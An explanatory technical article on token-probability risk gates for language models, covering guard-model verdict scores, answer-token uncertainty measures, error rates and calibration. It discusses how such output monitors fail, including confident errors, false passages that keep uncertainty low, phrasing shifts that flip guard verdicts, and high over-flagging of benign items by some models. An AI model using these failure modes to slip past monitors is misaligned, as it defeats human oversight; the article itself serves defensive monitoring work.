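# Abstention bands in token-probability risk gates for language models, and why they fail on rare inputs

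## What a token-probability risk gate does

A risk gate is a rule that checks a language model's outputs before they reach users. For each output, the gate takes a risk score from 0 to 1, meant to rise with the chance that the output is unsafe or wrong, and compares it with two limits. The gate passes the output if the score is below the lower limit and blocks it if the score is above the upper limit. The interval between the limits is the abstention band. If the score falls inside the band, the gate abstains and sends the output to a fallback, which may be a person, a stronger model, a search for supporting documents (retrieval) or a stock refusal. A token-probability risk gate computes its score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens, which are small pieces of text.

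Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clear a wasp nest from a loft. The chatbot drafts a reply that recommends a shop-bought insecticide and mentions in passing that some people use petrol. The operator has set the limits at 0.2 and 0.8. If the draft scores 0.06, the user sees it. If it scores 0.91, the user sees a refusal instead. If it scores 0.47, it goes to the fallback, which determines what the user sees. The same draft can have any of these outcomes, depending on its score and the operator's limits.

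*Split the Labor* (2026) states the three-way rule of asserting above a high threshold, rejecting below a low one, and abstaining in between, but the system it describes uses a single threshold. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for the Python library MAPIE, uses a language model to grade answers for made-up content and searches for a pair of thresholds on the model's score. If a gate has only one threshold, the abstention band has no width and the gate never abstains.

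### Tokens, softmax and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary: often a whole word, sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. It writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

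$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to 1. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raise the first logit from 2 to 6 and that token takes 99%.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability or "logprob". It is 0 for a token with a probability of 1 and negative for any less likely token. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for Google's developers, Dong (2025) has a model classify a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. In the sample output, "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. Raising e to those powers gives probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Log-probabilities are convenient for longer texts because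 those of successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.5 make a sequence with a probability of 0.45.

All of these are probabilities that a token comes next given the text so far, not that a statement is true. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model had to say, with the single word "True" or "False", whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer a question. For two questions that the article covered only in part, the model answered "False" to one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" to the other with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI comments that confidence measures certainty in the classification and does not show whether the classification is correct. A risk gate relies on confidence and correctness going together often enough to be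 useful, and it fails on every confident error, meaning one whose score lies outside the abstention band on the wrong side.

### Whose tokens the gate reads

In the first of the two main uses, a separate model, called a guard model, judges the text. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It outputs its label as a verdict token, such as "unsafe" or "Yes", and the gate uses the probability of that token rather than the word itself.

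The pattern goes back to Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained further on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, with the rest kept for evaluation. The guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply, and a required output format. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. The guard's first word must be "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token for this model, so the probability of the first token can serve as a score. Other guards answer "harmful" or "unharmful", or "yes" or "no" (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content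 Moderation*).

A guard of this kind outputs only its verdict word by default. To get a score from a guard built on the same format, *TWGuard* (2026) had to exponentiate the first token's log-probability. The exact formulas matter, and the next section gives them. In each case, a judgment about a whole conversation ends up in one next-token distribution. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a drawback of this. In a request that mentioned credit card details, just moving the phrase could flip a guard's verdict, and guards became extremely confident even when a suspicious pattern was spurious.

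Some guards give a probability at every position while the reply is still being generated. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes one such guard, which needs a rule for turning these probabilities into a verdict. A simple threshold on the running probability flags replies because of isolated spikes. A rule that waits for a long run of high values cannot flag a harmful reply that is only a few tokens long. The guard's developers therefore combine two rules, one for a single token with a very high probability and one for two suspicious tokens in a row.

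In the second main use, which needs no guard, the gate reads the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, on the theory that a model spreads its probability over many continuations when it does not know a fact. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 models in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*. On a set of trivia questions, one model was right 84.4% of the time. Discarding the 5% of answers with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy on the rest to 86.0%, and discarding 25% raised it to 92.6%. This measure required sampling several answers per question and grouping them by meaning, so it takes more computation than reading one answer's tokens. On grade-school mathematics problems, none of their measures distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

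A low token probability is also harder to interpret in a free-form answer than in a verdict. A verdict token has only one plausible alternative, so a low probability indicates uncertainty about the verdict. In a free-form answer, a token may have a low probability just because the same fact could be worded in several ways.

The two uses sometimes overlap. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the answering model's own output distributions, as in the second use, but estimates a safety risk, namely the probability that a reply will be unsafe when complete, given how it begins. To get a reference value for that probability, it samples many completions from the same point and calculates the share that a safety judge marks as unsafe.

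Either way, the operator needs access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has it. For closed models, access depends on the provider and changes over time. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return token log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the feature had stopped working and was told that Gemini 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from several of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models under some request settings and server errors under others. A gate on a closed model can therefore lose its input when the model version changes, which is a practical reason to use a guard model that the operator runs in-house.

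### Counting a gate's errors

The easiest gate to start with has a single limit and no band. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe.

| | Gate blocks | Gate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Safe outputs (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

A false positive is a safe output that the gate blocks, and a false negative is an unsafe output that it passes. Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the gate blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe outputs that it blocks, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The same definitions apply to a gate that detects mistakes, with "wrong" in place of "unsafe" and "right" in place of "safe".

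Lowering the threshold blocks more unsafe content but also more safe content, so both recall and the false positive rate rise. The guard in *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) blocks when the probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold that the customer's administrator can set anywhere from 0 to 1. The paper gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as sample settings.

A gate can have high recall or a low false positive rate and still be a bad gate, so neither rate means much without the other. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a range of models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 92% on the harmful items but also flagged 85% of the benign ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged just 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

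The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Hu deliberately balanced harmful and benign items, but unsafe outputs are rare in most live traffic. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs in the table were unsafe, the same two rates would give 8 correct blocks and about 50 false ones.

Papers differ in which event they count as "positive". *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system that either trusts a model's label or escalates the item to a human reviewer, and it counts trust as the positive event. Its false positive is therefore a wrong label that the system trusts, which is closer to the false negative in the table above. Its false negative is a correct label that a human reviews unnecessarily.

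Once the gate has an abstention band, some of the 1,000 outputs are no longer in the table, and every rate depends on how one counts them. The kind of score the gate uses also begins to matter. A score ranks cases well if unsafe outputs mostly get higher numbers than safe ones. It gives correct probabilities if, for example, about 70% of the outputs that score about 0.7 are unsafe. Halving every score preserves the ranking but makes correct probabilities wrong.

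### The gate's abstention and the model's refusal

Much of the literature uses "abstention" to mean a model's refusal to answer a query. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it this way, with "I don't know" as the plain case. The model writes such a refusal token by token, like any other reply. A gate's abstention is instead the result of comparing a risk score with two limits, so a gate can abstain on a fluent answer whose wording shows no doubt. It can also pass a refusal, because a model may write one in which every token has a probability close to 1, and the gate will then give it a low risk score.

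Token probabilities and hedge words pick out different cases. Tomani and colleagues compared probability-based uncertainty with a count of the hedge words ("perhaps", "maybe") in the model's reply. The probabilities were noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the hedge words hardly did. The hedge words were more useful for questions that have no answer, and caught about half of them.

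A model can also be given the limit directly, for instance by an instruction to answer only if it is at least 80% sure. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the model must then have the option to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being correct, and apply the threshold to that estimate. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that putting thresholds or penalties in the prompt had only a partial effect on abstention. After training on two thresholds, the open model OLMo 3 followed new thresholds inconsistently, and it stopped abstaining when the experimenters added one line to the prompt. After training on four, the share of questions it answered tracked the stated threshold, but the model still failed a test that the experimenters had specified in advance. A gate avoids this inconsistency because it always compares the same score with the same limits,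 though the score may not be a sound basis for deciding whether to answer.

Some guard models are hybrids, such as the Qwen3Guard family, which outputs a middle label, "controversial", as text. According to Wang and Li, an operator can treat all controversial cases as unsafe or all as safe, but cannot widen or narrow the middle category, as one could with a band of scores. They also object that such a label raises the cost of human review, but this applies equally to any band that uses a person as its fallback.

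Users often cannot tell the two kinds of abstention apart. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a gate for prompts in Bangla with three outcomes: allow, review and refuse. The gate gets its scores from a small classifier that uses features of the text, not from token probabilities. A prompt that does not score high enough for refusal goes to "review" if the classifier gives no label a probability above 0.55. In the experiments, no person reviewed these prompts. The gate skipped the call to the chatbot and returned a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, so the user could read a refusal that no language model had written.

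## How token probabilities become a risk score

A risk gate has to reduce many token probabilities to a single number. This is simple for a guard model, because only the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens matter. The probabilities of an answer's own tokens can be summarized in several ways, and the same answer can be above the limit under one summary and below it under another.

### Scores from a verdict token

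A guard model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" still leaves some probability on other tokens. The usual score ignores those and takes the unsafe label's share of the probability that the two labels hold together:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{safe}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

where $z$ is a token's logit. Wang and Li use this formula, and Liu and colleagues write it for any number of labels, with all of them in the denominator. With two labels, only the gap between the logits counts: a gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a gap of 2 in favour of "unsafe" gives 0.88. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, as in the wasp-nest example, the gate abstains whenever the gap is smaller than about 1.4 in either direction.

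Dividing by the labels' total probability hides how large that total was. The risk score is 0.50 if the guard gives each label 0.48, but also if it gives each label 0.02 and spreads the other 0.96 over unrelated tokens. In the second case, the guard was probably about to write something other than a verdict, perhaps because the operator used the wrong prompt format. An operator can catch this by recording the labels' total and sending cases with a low total to the fallback.

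A vocabulary also tends to hold several tokens for one word, such as "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe a family of guard models from IBM that answer "Yes" if a risk is present and "No" if it is not, and a score that counts these variants together. It uses the $k$ most likely first tokens, with $k$ set to 20. After removing surrounding spaces and capital letters, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens that contain "yes" to get a total $U$, and of all that contain "no" to get a total $S$. The last step takes the logarithm of each total and applies a softmax:

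$$r = \frac{e^{\log U}}{e^{\log U} + e^{\log S}} = \frac{U}{U+S}$$

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the result is again a plain share.

Suppose the guard assigns probabilities of 0.42 to "Yes", 0.06 to " yes", 0.45 to "No" and 0.03 to " no". The two-token formula uses only "Yes" and "No" and gives 0.42 / 0.87 = 0.48. The summed version, which adds the variants of each label, gives 0.48 / 0.96 = 0.50. The difference is small here but grows if one label has more of its probability in variants. With "Yes" at 0.30, " yes" at 0.25 and "No" at 0.40, the two scores are 0.43 and 0.58.

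The logarithm is easy to leave out when implementing this formula. A softmax applied directly to two totals between 0 and 1 can only give results between 0.27 and 0.73. Totals of 0.95 and 0.05 would then give a score of 0.71 instead of 0.95, and a gate with limits of 0.2 and 0.8 would abstain on every input.

Matching on parts of words also counts "Not" and "Note" towards the safe total, because both contain "no". A guard trained to answer in one word gives them almost no probability, but an ordinary chat model used as a guard might well begin its reply with "Note that". If none of the top 20 tokens contains "no", $S$ is zero and the score is exactly 1.

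In the worked example, "No" is the most likely token, so the guard would output "No" with a risk score of 0.50. In their benchmarks, Padhi and colleagues used the output token as the label to compute precision and recall, and used the probability for measures that need a score. An operator who sets limits on the score therefore has to measure the error rates again.

This calculation requires the operator to know where the verdict appears in the output. Qwen3Guard opens with the fixed text "Safety:" and then gives its label. Wang and Li, whose own guard competes with Qwen3Guard, correctly note that the first token carries no usable verdict, and they argue that operators therefore cannot tune Qwen3Guard's sensitivity through token probabilities. But an operator who runs the model could read the probabilities of "Safe", "Unsafe" and "Controversial" at the position after the colon and apply the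 formula for three labels.

Guards that reason before they answer are a harder case. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight guard that works through a policy supplied by the developer in a chain of thought before it decides. The probability of its verdict token depends on the reasoning it has just written. If that reasoning ends in "so this breaks the policy", the verdict will follow with a probability near 1, even if a second run would have reasoned its way to the opposite verdict. The probability a gate needs is an average over the possible chains of reasoning $c$:

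$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, c)$$

Each run of the guard supplies one term of this sum, so the operator has to run it several times on the same text $x$ and average the results to estimate the sum.

### Scores from the answer's own tokens

Without a guard, the gate has to summarise a whole answer. In the table below, $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token in an $n$-token answer, and $q_i$ is the probability of candidate token $i$ at one position. The two largest values of $q_i$ are $q_{(1)}$ and $q_{(2)}$.

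| Measure | Definition | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean probability | $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$ | Log-probability of each written token |
| Minimum token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | Log-probability of each written token |
| Entropy | $H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$ | All candidates, or the top $K$ |
| Top-two margin | $q_{(1)} - q_{(2)}$ | The two most likely candidates |
| First-token confidence | $1 - H/\log K$ at the answer's first token | The top $K$ candidates |

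Entropy rises with uncertainty while the other four measures fall, so a gate can use one minus any of those four as a risk score. Entropy and margin each describe a single token position, so the gate has to average them over the answer or take the worst value.

The geometric mean corrects for length. The plain product of the probabilities shrinks with every token, so a hundred tokens at 0.99 each give 0.37, and a long answer looks doubtful even though no token in it is. The geometric mean of the same answer is 0.99. But averaging also makes a single doubtful token count for less as the answer gets longer. If a five-token answer has one token, say a year, at 0.30 and the other four at 0.99, its geometric mean is 0.78. If the same year appears in a fuller sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99, the geometric mean rises to 0.93, while the minimum token probability stays at 0.30.

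A gate that scores risk as one minus the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and abstains between 0.2 and 0.8, would give the short answer 0.22 and abstain. It would give the long answer 0.07 and pass it, although the year is just as doubtful. If the gate used one minus the lowest token probability instead, both answers would score 0.70 and it would abstain on both.

The minimum token probability also tends to fall as answers get longer. Suppose each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below 0.30 purely because another word would have done as well. A five-token answer then contains at least one such token about 10% of the time, a twenty-token answer 33% of the time and a 200-token answer 98% of the time. A gate that uses the minimum would therefore abstain on nearly all long answers. It could take the minimum over only names, dates and numbers, but it would first need a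 way to identify them.

Entropy and margin both depend on the alternatives to the written token, but they can rank the same cases differently. Suppose the top candidate has a probability of 0.5. If one rival has the other 0.5, the margin is 0 and the entropy, in natural logarithms, is 0.69. If fifty rivals have 0.01 each, the margin is 0.49 and the entropy is 2.65. The first case is more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy.

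### First-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, asked how much information one token position gives a gate. In a short factual answer, the first token often determines which person, place or date the model will name. They skipped spaces, punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:", took the 100 most likely tokens at the first remaining position, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. First-token confidence is $1 - H/\log 100$, where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. It is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

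Gabriel and Wang tested this method on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with semantic agreement, which uses the model's normal answer and ten more sampled at random. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the share of samples that agree with the normal answer. They measured each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

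| Signal | Answers generated per question | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement on exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement on the first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Confidence the model states as a number | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had a statistically significant lead over semantic agreement in three of the six model-dataset pairs, so Gabriel and Wang say that it matches the more compute-intensive method rather than beats it. The two signals have an average correlation of 0.67.

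They also checked whether the score merely tracked the length of the answer. On PopQA, the link with length almost disappeared once they controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA, a weak link remained for two of the three models. They did not compare first-token confidence with the geometric mean or any other likelihood of the whole answer, so the study does not show whether the first token is better than those scores, which take just as little compute.

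An AUROC of 0.820 means that in roughly 18% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the incorrect answer had the higher confidence. Gabriel and Wang do not expect the score to identify confident falsehoods reliably. If a model puts 0.98 on the first token of a wrong name, the distribution looks the same as it would for the right name. Where such errors matter for safety, Gabriel and Wang recommend retrieval, outside verification or human review. They limit their findings to short factual answers in English, given without supporting documents.

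This number is not on a probability scale, which matters when setting limits on it. Suppose a model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each. With $K = 100$, its first-token confidence is $1 - \log 2 / \log 100 = 0.85$, which looks safe even though the model favors neither name. With $K = 20$, the same distribution gives 0.77. As risk scores these are 0.15 and 0.23, and a lower limit of 0.2 falls between them. The study's results are unaffected because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a limit chosen at one value of $K$ is wrong at another.

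### What a low probability can mean

A token probability measures how plausible a wording is, and competing phrasings are only one reason it may be low. A model asked who wrote *Middlemarch* may split probability between "George" (Eliot) and "Mary" (Ann Evans), which are names for the same woman. If asked for the capital of Georgia, it may split probability between "Atlanta" and "Tbilisi" because the question does not specify which Georgia. If asked where a minor poet was born, it may split probability between "Leeds" and "Bradford" because it has not learned the answer. If the split is even each time, the score at that position is the same in all three cases, but the gate should pass the first answer, ask the user to clarify the second question, and send the third to retrieval.

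Some researchers try to separate these causes. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, treat the logits themselves as amounts of evidence. Their measure of ambiguity is high if the evidence is spread over several tokens. Their measure of missing knowledge is high if there is little evidence for any token. For the $K$ largest logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$ at a position, the latter is

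$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k + 1)}$$

As an example, they ask Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States is. With no further context, the logit for "Joe" is 30.62, and the model gives an answer that was correct when it was trained. If the prompt falsely says that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the logit for "Ol", the start of the false name, is 45.28. Epistemic uncertainty (EU), which is meant to measure how much knowledge the model lacks, falls from 0.045 to 0.033 over the five tokens listed for each prompt, even though the second prompt misled the model.

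The larger experiment showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues had a language model add plausible errors to the supporting passages for 3,000 questions, then gave the altered passages to three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. When a model had mostly answered a question correctly without a passage, the false passage often made its answers mostly wrong while uncertainty stayed low. They plotted uncertainty averaged over each answer's most confident tokens, so a few doubtful tokens elsewhere would not affect it. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations detected unreliable answers better. If a gate responds to uncertain answers by retrieving documents, a bad document can replace an answer the gate held back with a confident error that it passes.

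Another reason to be careful with EU is that adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers EU without changing the probabilities. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not fix the overall level of the logits, and EU may partly reflect quirks of a particular model.

### Learning the score from labelled errors

Instead of choosing one measure, an operator can combine several with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

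$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_m x_m)}}$$

The features $x_1, \dots, x_m$ might be the negative logarithms of the token probabilities' geometric mean and minimum, the average entropy, and the answer's length. People label a set of past answers as right or wrong, and a fitting procedure finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make those labels most probable.

Consider a score with two features and invented weights. Let $x_1$ be the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with a weight of 4, and let $x_2$ be the negative logarithm of the minimum, with a weight of 1.5. Let $b$ be −3. The five-token answer with the doubtful year then scores 0.45, the twenty-token one scores 0.29, and an answer whose tokens are all at 0.99 scores 0.05. A gate with limits of 0.2 and 0.8 abstains on both doubtful answers and passes the third. The extra tokens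 still lower the longer answer's score, but no longer enough to change the gate's decision.

Combining features helps only if they carry different information. Gabriel and Wang combined first-token confidence and semantic agreement in a logistic regression, which raised AUROC by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone.

The training labels determine what the risk score measures. In Gabriel and Wang's study, an answer counted as wrong if another language model, given a list of accepted answers, judged it wrong. That judge came from the same family as one of the three models tested, which Gabriel and Wang acknowledge may have introduced a bias.

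A guard model's verdict token reflects the labels the model was trained on. For Granite Guardian, three people independently labelled each prompt and response. Their instructions listed categories such as violence, profanity and unethical behaviour, and added anything "unsafe by common-sense". Agreement among them was 0.89 for unethical prompts and 0.67 for responses in the jailbreaking category, which covers attempts to talk a model out of its rules. A high risk score from Granite Guardian therefore means that a text resembles what these people called unsafe under these instructions. An operator with a different policy needs labels that follow that policy, at least to test the score against.

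Labels also set the base rate, the share of risky cases built into the score. For one round of labelling, Padhi and colleagues ran an early version of their guard on new material, and it flagged only 409 of 11,000 responses (3.7%) as unsafe. A random sample would have held few unsafe responses to learn from. They wanted hard and balanced examples, so they picked 1,000 responses on which the guard was unsure, 400 flagged and 600 not. If a logistic regression were trained on data with 40% unsafe cases and then run on traffic with 3.7%, with nothing else different, the odds behind every score would be about 17 times too high. Only about 5% of the outputs that scored 0.5 would be unsafe. The scores would still rank outputs in the same order, but they would be poorly calibrated, meaning they would no longer be correct probabilities.

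### Which scores are available in late 2026

The EU measure is the only score described here that requires an open-weight model, because it uses raw logits. A log-probability is a logit minus an amount that is the same for every token at that position, and that amount cannot be recovered from the log-probabilities. The other scores can be computed from log-probabilities alone, if the provider returns them.

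OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September without support for log-probabilities, according to its *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An operator who wants to score answers from the first three must therefore turn reasoning off, which may make the answers worse. It is unclear from OpenAI's changelog entry of 17 November whether GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol return log-probabilities.

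J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return log-probabilities on either of Google's developer platforms, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. Availability also depends on the interface. LossFunctionary noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API had dropped the log-probability fields, and someone replying on the company's forum called this "working as intended". Anthropic's Claude models do not offer log-probabilities.

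Developers report further restrictions on interfaces that do return log-probabilities. According to a reply in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the maximum is 20 alternatives per token, and log-probabilities disappear in some cases, such as when the model calls a function. Twenty is enough for Granite Guardian's formula but not for first-token confidence with $K = 100$. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got an empty list whenever the request forced the output into a fixed JSON format, which a developer would use to get a clean label. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, another user concluded that OpenAI removes special tokens and rescales the rest, so the returned values differ slightly from the model's own. A gate has to check for missing values and should abstain when it finds them, since code that reads an empty list as zero risk would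 pass every input for which the list is empty.

OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since 22 October and based on GPT-6 Luna, takes a developer's question about a text or image and can directly return a probability from 0 to 1 that the answer is yes. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) gives the example of a product photo with a 0.9 probability of visible damage, and lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens with no charge for output. One request can hold up to 400 questions, so an operator could ask about each forbidden category separately and set different limits. But the operator gets only the result, and cannot check how much probability the model put on anything other than yes or no.

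## Calibration and scores crowded at zero and one

A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are unsafe, so about 90% of the outputs that score 0.9 are unsafe. No formula for the score guarantees this, and the operator can check it only on labelled outputs. An operator who sets the abstention band from 0.2 to 0.8 usually wants doubtful cases to go to the fallback, but an overconfident guard gives many of them scores outside the band.

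### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the guard's confidence, meaning the probability that the guard gives to its own verdict. For an "unsafe" verdict that is the risk score $s$, and for a "safe" verdict it is $1 - s$, so with two labels confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. To compute ECE, one sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are correct:

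$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ the share that are correct and $\text{conf}_m$ their average confidence. An invented example with 100 verdicts and three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.65 | 12 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.010 |
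| 0.8 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 15 (75%) | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.98 | 54 (90%) | 0.08 | 0.048 |

The last column adds up to 0.078, an ECE of 7.8%. Published studies normally use 10 or 15 bins of equal width, but the bins here are uneven so that the first one matches an abstention band from 0.2 to 0.8. A gate with that band would abstain on the 20 verdicts in the first row, which contain 8 of the 19 errors. It would let through the other 11, which are confident errors, even though an ECE of 7.8% is good by the standards of real guards.

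A guard can have a low ECE without distinguishing safe outputs from unsafe ones. If 10% of outputs are unsafe, a guard that scores every output 0.1 has an ECE of zero.

ECE can also hide large differences between kinds of input. In Hu's benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B had an overall ECE of 36.8%, but 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on benign ones. The model flags nearly everything with high confidence, which is correct only when the item is harmful.

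### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With two labels and a logit gap $g = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$, the new score is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gap and pulls the score towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes it outwards.

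The operator chooses the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled outputs. The negative log-likelihood is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gives to the correct label at temperature $T$. Suppose a guard has a gap of 4 in favour of its verdict on every output and is right 80% of the time. Its raw confidence is 0.98, but the negative log-likelihood is lowest when the confidence is 0.80. That requires a gap of 1.39, so the fitted temperature is 4 / 1.39, or about 2.9.

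The next table shows what a temperature of 3 does to three outputs in a gate with limits of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Logit gap | Score at T = 1 | Decision | Score at T = 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | abstain | 0.58 | abstain |
| 3 | 0.95 | block | 0.73 | abstain |
| 5 | 0.99 | block | 0.84 | block |

The second output moves into the band, but the three outputs stay in the same order because dividing every gap by the same positive number keeps the larger gaps larger. No score crosses 0.5, so the guard's verdicts do not change either.

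The operator could get the same decisions without temperature scaling by moving the limits to 0.015 and 0.985. Temperature scaling therefore gives the gate no new information about which outputs are risky. It makes a limit of 0.8 correspond to an actual probability of roughly 0.8, which helps when people set the limits by judgment. They don't need it if they use labelled data to find the limits that work best.

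Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. All six models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. As expected, scaling did not change the error rate that remained after a person took over the half of the items on which the model was least confident.

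Both of Hu's halves came from the same pool of benchmarks, and a temperature improves calibration much less on data unlike the data used to fit it. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. On XSTest, the ECE of the original Llama Guard fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Its average ECE over seven sets of prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and on one set of harmful requests its ECE fell from 68.1% to 66.7%. For MD-Judge, a guard that only judges responses, the average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Temperatures fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better than those fitted on XSTest.

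Contextual calibration is a cruder method that needs no labelled data. The operator gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and notes the probabilities of the two labels, then divides the label probabilities of every real input by those values and rescales them to add up to 1. This adds the same constant to every logit gap, so unlike temperature scaling it can change verdicts. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, mostly by a few points or less. The exception was WildGuard, which assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5% for a single space. Correcting for that moved all of its scores far towards "unsafe", and its average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

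### From the nine-guard study to newer guards

Those results come from the first broad study of guard calibration, in which Liu and colleagues tested nine open guards on twelve benchmarks in 2024. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most confidences were between 90% and 100%. The best average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and they note that people usually consider an ECE above 10% poor. Overconfidence was common, but three of the nine guards, MD-Judge and the two versions of Aegis-Guard, were not overconfident, according to the study's appendix.

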